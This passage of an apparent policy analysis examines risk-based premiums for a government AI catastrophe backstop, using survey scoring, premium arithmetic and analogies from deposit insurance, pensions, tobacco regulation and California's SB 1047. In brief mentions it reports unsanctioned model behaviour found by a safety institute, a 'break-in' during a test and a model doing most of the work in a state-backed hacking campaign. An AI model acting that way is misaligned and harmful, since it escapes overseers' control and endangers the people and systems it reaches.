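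For the likelihood, Trout proposes a regular survey of independent experts, insurers, government agencies and the developers themselves. The developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk, and nobody can check an answer about a disaster that has never happened. He would deal with this by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works as follows:

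1. Each respondent answers a question, such as whether models of a certain size are high-risk or low-risk.
2. Each respondent also predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. The agency compares the actual shares with the average predictions. An answer that proves more common than people predicted earns money, and one that proves less common loses it. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the average predicted share.
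4. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose 60 percent of experts will have seen warning signs if the models are dangerous and 20 percent if they are safe, and everyone starts out considering the two cases equally likely. An expert who has seen a warning sign then puts the chance of danger at 75 percent, and so expects half of the other experts to have seen signs too. An expert who has seen nothing puts the chance of danger at one in three, and so expects a third of the others to have seen signs.

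If the models are dangerous and everyone is honest, 60 percent of respondents answer "high risk," while on average they predict that about 43 percent will. Because the answer is more common than predicted, those who give it earn money. If the models are safe, only 20 percent answer "high risk," against an average prediction of about 36 percent, and those who give that answer lose money. The table gives the scores.

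| | Answer "high risk" | Answer "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Models are dangerous | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Models are safe | −0.59 | +0.24 |

An expert who has seen a warning sign gives the top row a 75 percent weight, and so expects to gain 0.11 by answering "high risk" and lose 0.19 by answering "low risk." An expert who has seen no warning sign expects to gain 0.05 by answering "low risk" and lose 0.28 by answering "high risk." Both expect to do better by answering truthfully, and the agency never needs to find out whether the models are dangerous.

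The result holds only if respondents have nothing else to gain from their answers and expect most of the others to be honest. Developers could gain by understating risk. If a $100 million fee depends on the average answer of 100 respondents, a developer that reports no risk can reduce its fee by about $1 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout suggests either paying a much larger reward or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

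Ignoring those answers removes the reason to understate the risk, but a developer's answers would still affect what its competitors pay, so it could raise their fees by exaggerating. Trout sees an advantage in this, because developers that agreed to understate the risk together would each be tempted to break the agreement. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts far outnumber the developers. Even so, the survey would give every developer, safe or not, a small way to raise its rivals' costs. Trout says the few studies of the method agree with the theory, but it needs more testing.

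The safety leader's fee would depend on how the agency worded its questions. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Two developers that used the same amount would pay about the same, however different their precautions were. To reward the safety leader, the agency would have to ask about each developer by name, and the answers would then partly reflect which companies the experts knew and liked. Developers would also owe the fee for each training run, however well the model sold. Like other lump-sum charges, it might discourage a rival from training a new model, but it would not raise the price of the models the rival already sells.

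Trout would also spend some of the money on safety research that helps developers reduce their fees. Developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would add money using a formula called quadratic financing. The formula sets a project's total funding by taking the square root of each contribution, adding the roots and squaring the sum. If five developers give a project $1 million each, it receives $25 million, of which $20 million is public money. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that many developers want, which would help rivals catch up with the safety leader.

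### Inspecting safety practices

Charging careful developers less requires someone to check how careful they are. The insurance startup AIUC already does this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC tests a customer's agents against its own standard, and that the results affect the price and availability of cover. According to CSIS, outside evaluators repeat the checks every quarter. But AIUC's customers are companies that build or use agents, and insuring a frontier developer against a catastrophe would be much harder.

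Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), a report led by AIUC, that test results can partly replace the accident records insurers normally rely on. The length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so records of past losses would go out of date quickly anyway. They suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because no private evaluator could produce such scores.

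Policymakers have so far offered certified developers legal protection instead of cheaper insurance. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law that lets the state license up to five private verifiers from July 2027. A company whose AI system passes can use the result as evidence in court. The government could use the same kind of certificate to set backstop premiums.

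Developers could game such a certificate. If they choose and pay their own certifiers, the lenient ones will attract the most business. The companies that check AI systems also lose little when their assessments are wrong. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite estimates of more than 500 such firms in the United Kingdom and say that few if any hold the national accreditation body's certification. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims. An inspector with access to a lab would see more, but would still depend on the lab's staff to show them what matters.

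A rating based on written procedures would also favor companies that write good procedures, whether or not their staff follow them. Trout (2025) warns that a company can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for instance by destroying records of its own negligence.

The law scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will be able to price the risk of individual AI companies. They expect premiums to depend on things that are easy to check, such as the scale of a company's operations and the industries that use its products. Trout, who now works for AIUC, accepts that pricing individual companies will be hard, but argues that even crude premiums would make developers more cautious about how much they deploy. Such premiums would be exposure-based, however, so a scheme that promised to reward good practice could easily spend its first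 years charging every developer by size, including the safety leader.

### Which developer would rate best in 2026

Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-focused, would do well on some measures and badly on others. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave early access to operators of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems first. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, shipped 423 security fixes that month using the model, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

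An inspector of safety practices would probably credit Anthropic for holding back Mythos. Under an exposure-based rating, the same model would count against the company, because a thief or a careless employee could do so much damage with it. The head of the National Security Agency told senators that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours," Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report. The Trump administration later used export controls to restrict two newer Anthropic models, so the company's caution did not stop the government from treating it as a risk.

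Incident records don't settle the ranking either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against dozens of targets, and that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. One rater could see this as a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, and another as evidence that the company watches for misuse and discloses it. A rater might ignore the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, when rating OpenAI's commercial products, but would weigh it heavily when rating the company's internal controls. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned behavior in models from both companies, so its findings do little to help rank them.

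Charging developers for incidents would also discourage them from reporting any. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If each report raised a developer's premium, the company that monitored its models most closely would find the most incidents and pay the most. American aviation avoids this problem by removing names from reports of near misses and giving the people who file them some protection from punishment. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year. A government that wanted AI developers to report as openly could not also use the reports to set their premiums.

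A developer deciding whether to support risk-based premiums would therefore have to guess which measure the government would choose. Whether it supported them, and whether its rivals opposed them, would probably depend on whether each got a say in that choice.

### How much money is at stake

The premium also depends on how much the backstop covers. CSIS puts the AIUC-led report's industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, but this is only a rough guide. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues call the proportions of their AI scheme illustrative, and they put the industry layer of the American nuclear scheme at about $13 billion. They also estimate that private markets could, with difficulty, absorb losses up to the low tens of billions. A pool of $20 billion is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody has proposed that exact figure.

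Suppose, as an illustration, that each year there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that uses up the whole $20 billion. The expected cost would be $200 million a year, or $40 million for each of five developers paying equally. That is about 0.06 percent of revenue for a developer that brings in $65 billion a year.

If the safety leader has half the risk of each of its four rivals and the premiums reflect this, the leader pays about $22 million and each rival about $44 million. If these were per-use charges, they would meet the condition for the leader to profit, since the four rivals together would pay eight times as much as the leader and the condition requires only five times. But the $22 million gap between the leader's premium and each rival's is 0.03 percent of $65 billion in revenue, too little for customers to notice in the price.

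Other assumptions give much larger premiums, as the next table shows. Each row assumes five equal payers with revenue of $65 billion each.

| Assumption | Annual cost per developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion of cover, 1% chance of full use | $40 million | 0.06% |
| $20 billion of cover, 5% chance | $200 million | 0.3% |
| $20 billion of cover at a private insurer's likely price | $240–400 million | 0.4–0.6% |
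| $1 trillion of cover, 1% chance | $2 billion | 3% |
| $10 trillion of cover, 1% chance | $20 billion | 31% |

The private price comes from Trout's conversations with insurers, who told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover. The rate for cyber insurance is typically 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Applying the AI rate to $20 billion only illustrates what insurers' caution might cost, because Trout expects hardly any insurer to offer AI cover much beyond $500 million.

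A government would probably charge less than a private insurer, because it has no shareholders to satisfy and can borrow after a disaster. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, the Price-Anderson system has brought the government a modest net gain. An AI backstop would have to charge far more to affect competition.

The largest figures are not absurd as estimates of harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, and some experts worry that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic. But a legislature that charged the full expected cost of such a disaster would take nearly a third of each developer's revenue. In the $1 trillion case, a safety leader with half its rivals' risk would pay about $1.1 billion a year, while each rival would pay about $2.2 billion. That gap, 1.7 percent of revenue, is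 large enough to lobby for.

If the pool collected money only after an accident, as the nuclear pool does, the industry would pay nothing in most years. If the $20 billion were split equally, each developer would suddenly owe $4 billion after an accident, but until then the riskiest developer would have no extra cost to pass on to its customers.

### When the conditions cost more than the premium

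Insurers often rely more on conditions than on price. Some cyber insurers, for example, refuse to cover companies that let employees log in without a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that a government could likewise ask for security measures and disclosure in exchange for a backstop.

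Such conditions could easily cost a developer more than its premium. Suppose cover requires an outside audit before each major release, and the audit delays a model by a month. If the model would have brought in $5 billion a year, the delay costs more than $400 million in revenue, about ten times the $40 million premium. The audit would cost the safety leader less if it already ran similar tests and had the records ready.

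A condition for joining the backstop that applied to every use of a model would affect prices more than the difference in premiums. If the government required developers to screen each request for dangerous content, and screening cost a rival 2 percent of its revenue, a rival with $65 billion of revenue would pay $1.3 billion a year, almost 60 times the $22 million gap between the premiums. A leader that already screened every request would have no new cost. As long as the backstop covered only tens of billions of dollars, a developer that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would gain more by lobbying over the conditions for joining than over the premiums.

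## What low-risk firms did in deposit insurance, pension insurance and tobacco

No AI developer has yet had to choose between flat and risk-based premiums. American banks, employers with pension plans and cigarette makers have faced similar choices, and their behavior gives some indication of what a safety-leading developer would do.

### Who asked for risk-based deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays depositors when an American bank fails. Banks pay for the insurance through premiums, and for almost sixty years the law made the FDIC charge every bank the same rate per dollar of deposits. By the end of 1991, after a wave of failures, the Bank Insurance Fund was $7 billion short. That December Congress passed the FDIC Improvement Act, which required the agency to introduce risk-based premiums by 1994. It did so in January 1993, a year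 early. The agency had supported the change, according to *A Remarkable Turnaround*, a chapter of its official history.

The FDIC argued that flat premiums subsidize risk. In a study chapter that it mainly drafted and Tax Notes published, it warned that "more conservatively run banks may be paying for the excesses of others." It added that banks taking advantage of the subsidy would grow faster than banks that did not. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the Treasury's banking reform plan left out genuine risk-based premiums.

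Healthy banks had every reason to agree with the FDIC, but the complaint made on their behalf in Congress was about the coverage of uninsured deposits, meaning those above the insurance limit. The FDIC usually repaid these deposits when a large bank failed but not always when a small one did. At a May 1991 hearing, published as the House Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization's *Economic Implications of the "Too Big to Fail" Policy* (1991), Iowa congressman Jim Nussle said his state's bankers ran "the healthiest banks in the Nation" and paid premiums that went to cover uninsured deposits. The list of documents added to the hearing record includes a Chicago Clearing House Association news release headed "Chicago Bankers Oppose Too Big Too Fail."

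That policy accounted for very little of the banks' bill. William Seidman, the FDIC's chairman, testified that over five years the agency had protected uninsured depositors on these grounds at only four banks, at a cost of less than $1 billion, or about 3.5 percent of its losses. Premiums that fully reflected risk would have saved the healthiest banks much more than ending the policy would have.

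Small banks cared at least as much about the amount of cover. Seidman told the subcommittee that without extensive deposit insurance, money would flow from small banks to large ones that the government might rescue. *Obstacles to Optimal Policy* (Kroszner and Strahan, 2001) notes that a flat rate tends to subsidize smaller and riskier banks at the expense of larger, safer ones, and that past lobbying for flat rates fits this pattern. Iowa's bankers thought they were subsidizing the big banks, while economists thought that large banks were subsidizing small banks as a group. Both could be right if Iowa's banks were safer than most small banks. AI developers are likely to disagree in the same way about who is subsidizing whom.

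Kroszner and Strahan also tested how well private interests and political factors, such as a member's ideology, explained House members' votes on three amendments to the 1991 act and on its final passage. The rivalries between large and small banks and between banks and insurers consistently influenced the votes, while consumer interests had little influence. Private interests explained the votes on two of the three amendments better than political factors did. But the act also set rules for closing weak banks and raised the amount the FDIC could borrow, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for risk-based premiums.

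On this evidence, the regulator led the push and the safer banks at most followed. Safe banks could gain from risk-based premiums even if their rivals' prices didn't change, because their own bills would be smaller. Premiums had nearly tripled since 1989, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A Citizen's Guide To Banking Reform*, and Congress was going to collect the money from banks one way or another.

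### What the best-rated banks gained

The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses first) and bank examiners' judgment. The table shows how the rates for the best and worst groups changed, in cents per $100 of deposits.

| Period | Best-rated banks | Worst-rated banks | Difference for a bank with $1 billion of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to May 1995 | 23 | 31 | $0.8 million a year |
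| June to December 1995 | 4 | 31 | $2.7 million a year |
| From 1996 | 0 | 27 | $2.7 million a year |

At first the risk-based system was close to a flat one. The law kept the lowest rate at 23 cents per $100 of deposits until the fund had $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits. The average bank paid 23.2 cents, so a top-rated bank with $1 billion of deposits paid only about $20,000 a year less than an average bank of the same size. The worst-rated banks paid a third more than the best.

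When the fund reached its target in 1995, the FDIC cut the lowest rate and left the highest where it was, hoping that the wider gap would push weak banks to improve. But few banks were still weak, and almost 92 percent had the top rating. The FDIC attributes this to the incentives in the new premiums and to the recovery in banking. The premiums gave banks with the top rating no advantage over one another. The FDIC's premium income fell from $5.6 billion in 1994 to $25 million in 1997.

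There are only a few AI developers, they hire from the same pool of researchers and they can copy one another's published safeguards, so they might catch up with a safety leader as quickly as banks did. But bank failures fell from 127 in 1992 to 13 in 1994 largely because interest rates dropped and the economy grew, and AI developers can't count on similar luck.

Banks had more reason to fight over premiums than AI developers would. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Legislation (Including Budgetary Implications)* explains that banks earn thin margins, so a small change in premiums can change their profits a lot. A healthy bank earns about $1 a year on every $100 of assets. If deposits fund most of those assets, a premium difference of 8 cents per $100 of deposits equals nearly 8 percent of its profit. In the earlier example of a $20 billion AI backstop,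 the premium gap between a safety leader and its rivals was 0.03 percent of revenue. If banks with more at stake left the lobbying to their regulator, an AI developer has little reason to do more.

Some institutions stopped paying for others more quickly by leaving their insurance fund. Savings associations, which mainly made home loans, had a separate fund that was still far below its target in 1995. They had to keep paying at least 23 cents per $100 of deposits when the best banks paid 4, so some moved deposits into the banks' fund, despite rules meant to prevent it. The FDIC expected the stronger associations to be the most successful at this, which would leave the weaker fund with the riskier members. In 1996 Congress closed most of the gap with a one-time charge of 65.7 cents per $100 on the savings associations' deposits, which raised $4.5 billion. It also made banks help pay the interest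 on bonds left over from the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. A safe AI developer might also prefer leaving a shared pool to arguing over its prices, if the law let it buy cover elsewhere.

The FDIC also had a long record of losses to work from. Its staff calculated that premiums of 4 to 5 cents per $100 would have covered the fund's costs from 1950 to 1980, and the agency set the 1995 rates with that figure in mind. Its forecasts were still poor. In October 1991 it predicted that the fund would be $18.3 billion to $28.9 billion short in 1993, the Competitive Enterprise Institute reports, but the fund was back above zero that year. Developers would know that an agency setting premiums for AI catastrophes had no past failures to study, and that its first premiums could be wrong by a much larger factor.

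### The banks that had never paid

From 1996 a new bank with a good rating could insure its deposits without ever paying a premium. Brokerage firms such as Merrill Lynch moved billions of dollars of customers' cash into insured accounts at banks they owned. Older banks, whose premiums had rebuilt the fund in the early 1990s, objected that fast-growing newcomers were diluting it. The fund's target was a percentage of all insured deposits. If those deposits grow by 10 percent and nobody pays in, a fund with $1.25 per $100 of insured deposits falls to about $1.14, and the older banks may have to start paying again because of other banks' growth.

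Congress addressed the complaint in the *Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005*, which became law in amended form in February 2006. The bill repealed the rules on free insurance, so that the FDIC could charge every bank again, and gave banks that had paid in the past credits toward future premiums. The FDIC divided about $4.7 billion in credits according to the banks' size at the end of 1996. One congressional supporter of the credit told a House hearing that it was "critically important," because premiums limit how much banks can lend in their communities.

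Established banks pressed for a deposit insurance rule that favored them over newcomers. But the rule gave credits for past payments, so a reckless old bank received one while a careful new bank did not. The credit also did little to raise newcomers' prices relative to older banks', because it was in effect a lump sum. An old bank that took in another deposit used up its credit a little faster, so the deposit cost it as much as it cost a new bank. AI developers could not ask for such a credit when a backstop began, since none of them would have paid anything yet, but they might ask for one when later entrants arrived.

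Small banks kept asking for more coverage in these years. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2001, a member of Congress said the funding problems of community banks should be the subcommittee's highest priority and wanted to hear from witnesses about higher insurance limits for local government deposits. A developer negotiating over an AI backstop would probably also ask for more coverage, and might accept a worse premium in return for a higher limit.

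Arguments about the rating formula went on for another decade. In 2016 the American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, generally supported the FDIC's revised formula for banks with less than $10 billion of assets, which already included several of its suggestions. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Comments on FDIC Proposal for Small Bank Assessments* (2016) lists three remaining objections: an index based on the types of loans a bank made, the weight given to one measure of capital, and a factor for asset growth. The association wanted the FDIC to look at how each bank's own loans had performed. For example, the index would charge a bank more for making construction loans, even if it had made them for twenty years without losing money, because construction loans had gone bad at other banks.

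This is again the choice between exposure-based and practice-based ratings, and the association wanted practice-based ones. It represents both safe and risky banks, so it could not easily ask for a formula that helped some members at the expense of others. Frontier developers are few and rich enough to lobby on their own, so one of them is more likely to ask for a formula that suits it alone, which no single bank did.

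### The pension surcharge of 1987

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency, pays workers' pensions, up to a limit, when their employer goes bankrupt with too little money in its pension plan. Until 1987 it charged every single-employer plan the same premium per participant, so companies with well-funded plans subsidized those with underfunded ones. In 1986 LTV, a large steelmaker, went bankrupt with plans that were roughly $2 billion short.

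Congress responded in 1987 by raising the annual premium from $8.50 to $16 per participant and adding a surcharge for underfunded plans. The surcharge was $6 for every $1,000 of underfunding per participant, up to $34. A company with 10,000 participants and a fully funded plan paid $160,000 a year. If its plan was short by $3,000 per participant, it paid $340,000. If the plan was short by $20,000 per participant, it paid $500,000 instead of the $1.36 million it would have owed without the cap.

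Companies with well-funded plans did better than they would have if Congress had raised the same money from a flat charge, but they were still worse off than before because their premium had nearly doubled. The same was true of the safer firm in the two-firm example when the charges were 5 and 7.

The cap favored companies with the most underfunded plans, because a company that had reached it paid nothing more if its plan fell further behind. Congress raised the cap in 1990 and voted in 1994 to phase it out, so the charge came to reflect underfunding more closely. An AI premium might develop the same way, with a slight difference between safer and riskier developers at first that grows if accidents show it to be too small.

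These terms show who gained from the surcharge but not who asked for it. Raising rivals' costs is an unlikely motive, because the surcharge could cost a company with 10,000 participants at most $340,000 a year, which would hardly affect the price of steel. A company with a well-funded plan had a simpler reason to support the surcharge, which was to pay less toward the next pension failure like LTV's.

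Underfunding is also easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. An actuary can estimate it from the plan's assets and the pensions it has promised, although the estimate depends on the assumed interest rate. The insurer loses money when a plan is underfunded and the employer goes bankrupt, but the surcharge ignored the chance of bankruptcy, so a profitable company owed as much as a failing one with the same shortfall. An exposure-based AI premium would similarly ignore how likely a developer is to cause a loss.

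### Philip Morris and the FDA

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, argued in court in the late 1990s that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. In February 2000, a month before the Supreme Court ruled in its favor, the company announced that it was open to regulation. It then lobbied for a law giving the FDA that authority until Congress passed one in June 2009.

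Philip Morris's competitors strongly opposed the bill. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades," in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Lorillard, a smaller company, said the bill would give its larger rivals an advantage. Both companies expected tighter limits on advertising, which little-known brands need more than Marlboro does. Bob Levy, the chairman of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Investor's Business Daily that the rules would lock in Philip Morris's market share. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, conceded that it could strengthen the company's position.

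The law also helped the market leader by protecting existing products. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, point out that cigarettes already on sale on February 15, 2007 did not need the FDA's approval, while new products generally did. This protected Camel as well as Marlboro, so it hurt future competitors more than existing ones. Glantz and colleagues, who criticize the law on public health grounds, think even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company was already on top. The law also funded the FDA's work through fees on tobacco companies, divided largely by market share. Philip Morris therefore paid the largest fee, and its advantage came from the rules rather than the fees.

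Philip Morris's motives are unusually well documented, because lawsuits forced the company to release its internal files. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone used them for a 2005 study of why it wanted regulation. *Thank You for Regulating*, Barker's law review article on an earlier version of the bill, draws heavily on their work. Between 1990 and 1997, the company fell from second to 147th in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired corporations, and its shares lost $83.2 billion in value in 1998 and 1999. Its executives hoped that regulation would make the company respectable again and reduce lawsuits. They also thought that regulation was inevitable, and that a Republican Congress would write a milder law than a Democratic one would.

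In a 1998 paper, Philip Morris's lawyers described a system in which adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking and the government would keep them informed. Glantz and colleagues read this as a plan to move liability away from the manufacturer. The company's own market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's (2005) account of McDaniel and Malone's study. A lawyer for Philip Morris's parent company said publicly that supporting the bill would "solidify" its reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker.

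Barker adds that regulation would keep new companies out of the market. He bases this on George Stigler's general theory that firms use regulation to restrict entry, not on a company document. Barker also doubts that Philip Morris would have gained from weaker competitors. Less advertising would probably mean fewer smokers, and a company with half the market would have to raise its share to almost 56 percent to make up for a 10 percent fall in total sales. Earlier agreements and constitutional protection of speech had also left the FDA few advertising rules to tighten. He concludes that the split in the industry "remains a mystery."

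Philip Morris clearly led the push for regulation, and raising its rivals' costs was probably a welcome side effect. The documents contain much more evidence that it was motivated by its reputation, lawsuits and fear of a worse law. A safety-leading AI developer could support regulation for the same three reasons, even if the rules didn't raise its rivals' costs.

Philip Morris also hid some of its lobbying. Barker reports that it criticized two early FDA bills in public while privately rallying support for them, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress. Its support was also conditional. When a draft in 2000 failed to protect the company from damages in state courts, its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures* shows the company courting shopkeepers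 at the same time by assuring them that the bill's advertising rules would not favor adults-only stores. A developer's silence on backstop pricing is therefore weak evidence that it has no preference. If it does support such pricing, the conditions it sets will be better evidence of its reasons than its press releases.

The tobacco case resembles frontier AI in some ways. A few large, unpopular companies dominated the industry and faced lawsuits that could ruin them. But Philip Morris, the largest, sold cigarettes that were no safer than anyone else's. Nobody disputed the scale of the harm, either. The government estimated that smoking was killing about 438,000 Americans a year, whereas the AI catastrophes that a backstop would cover have never happened. The law also regulated products and advertising instead of charging companies based on risk. The case suggests that a large developer would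 back rules it could easily tolerate, but it is much weaker evidence that the safest developer would ask for a premium.

Railroads backed the creation of a federal regulator in 1887, and Barker describes them as largely united behind it because they hoped it would end the price wars that were ruining them. A rule that a whole industry wants probably reduces competition at customers' expense. Raising rivals' costs is a more plausible motive when one company wants the rule and the others fight it, as in tobacco. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supported the same premium, that would suggest none of them expected to lose much by it.

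### Statistical evidence on uneven burdens

Case studies cannot show how often regulation helps some firms at the expense of others. In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas looked for this pattern in workplace safety and pollution rules across American manufacturing. They distinguished a rule's direct cost, which lowers a firm's profits, from the indirect benefit the firm gets if the rule costs its competitors more.

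Bartel and Thomas give two reasons why the same rule can cost firms different amounts. One is the cost of complying. If a filter costs $10 million a year to run, it adds $1 to the cost of each unit at a factory that makes 10 million units and $10 at a factory that makes 1 million. The other is enforcement, since inspectors may visit some kinds of firms more often or treat them more strictly. Bartel and Thomas related wages and profits to the enforcement of the rules and concluded that some firms did benefit indirectly. Those that gained tended to be large, unionized companies in the older industrial states, and those that lost were smaller, nonunion companies, often in the South.

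This supports the theory of raising rivals' costs. But the advantage came from size, location and labor contracts, so a company could have it without running a safer factory. For AI, the study suggests that the developer with the most revenue would gain from costly conditions, because it could spread the cost of an audit team over more customers. That developer might or might not be the safety leader.

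The study is limited as evidence about lobbying because industry-wide data can show that profits rose where a rule was strictly enforced, but not which companies wanted the rule. The rule's effect on profits is also hard to isolate. Gray (1986), in *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity*, found that the workplace and pollution agencies aimed their enforcement at industries that were doing poorly on safety and pollution. Those industries may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having older plants.

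Gray studied the direct cost to productivity and found signs that part of it was a one-time cost of adjusting to the rules, so the long-run burden might be smaller than he estimated. If the same is true for AI, a condition such as an outside audit would hurt a less careful developer most in the first year or two, while it hired staff and built the systems it lacked. After that it would face only the running cost, which the safety leader pays too. To gain a lasting advantage, a safety leader would need conditions that remained more expensive for its rivals than for itself, such as screening every request, and its rivals would fight those conditions hardest.

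## Where the leading labs stood on SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two frontier AI safety bills written by state senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. The leading developers' letters about these bills are the closest thing to a record of how the companies respond to rules that would cost some of them more than others.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both assigned duties to developers by size rather than measured risk, and neither set a premium. SB 1047 based size on the computing power and money used to train a model, while SB 53 based it on computing power and the company's revenue. These are crude measures of exposure. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $99 million on training a model would have had no duties, however dangerous the model was.

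### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also applied to models made by training a covered model further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision. The definition also included other harms of similar gravity.

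Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for and manage these dangers. It had to carry out the tests before releasing the model, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance. It had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

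The bill also covered companies that run large computing clusters. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation hurt people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximum was $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. Developers of any size owed nothing if they followed the rules.

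Two provisions dealt with companies that try to avoid paying. A contract could not waive or shift liability for breaking the law, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's standard terms, which limits liability to twelve months of fees, would probably have been unenforceable. And if a developer had set up its subsidiaries to keep its assets out of reach, a court could make the affiliated companies pay too.

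Under the provision closest to a risk-based premium, courts judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care were to consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. Suppose two developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of contributing to $10 billion of harm. If courts would hold the one with the better protocol liable in 20 percent of such cases and the other in 60 percent, the first's expected liability is $20 million a year and the second's is $60 million. Because the second's cost is more than twice the first's, the first developer would gain in the two-firm model if both built the cost into their prices, which a judgment-proof developer might not do.

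The legislature finished passing SB 1047 on August 29, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems.

### What Anthropic wanted taken out

In a July 2024 letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if the committee made all the changes it listed. It proposed that developers of models costing more than $100 million publish a safety protocol whose contents they chose. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed to it would share the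 liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic called this last part the core of its proposal. It argued that a laptop maker can't prevent a terrorist from using the laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. The developer therefore has a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

The letter asked for about a dozen other changes, some of them minor. The table lists the main ones, the companies each original provision would have burdened most, and how the bill ended up.

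| Provision | What Anthropic asked for | Who would have paid most | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division, a new state agency to set safety standards | Abolish it | Every covered developer | Abolished, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Lawsuits before any harm | Narrow them sharply | Developers furthest from the state's standards | Narrowed |
| Uniform pricing of computing power and AI models | Remove it | Sellers of either, especially cloud companies | Removed |
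| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove them | Cloud companies | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Limit it to employees reporting false statements or breaches of the protocol | Companies with many contractors | Still broad, and still covering contractors |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Allow 15 days | Every covered developer | Kept at 72 hours |

Anthropic also wanted to drop criminal penalties and to let courts order developers to lock up a dangerous model's parameters instead of deleting them.

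The identity checks are the clearest case of a provision that would have cost a rival more than it cost Anthropic. Google both develops frontier models and rents out computing power, while Anthropic is a customer of cloud companies. Leaving the checks in would have been an easy way to burden Google, but Anthropic asked the committee to delete them, on the grounds that they duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with how safely developers behave. Anthropic also had some stake of its own, because cloud companies might have passed on the cost and would have had to be able to switch off a customer's training run.

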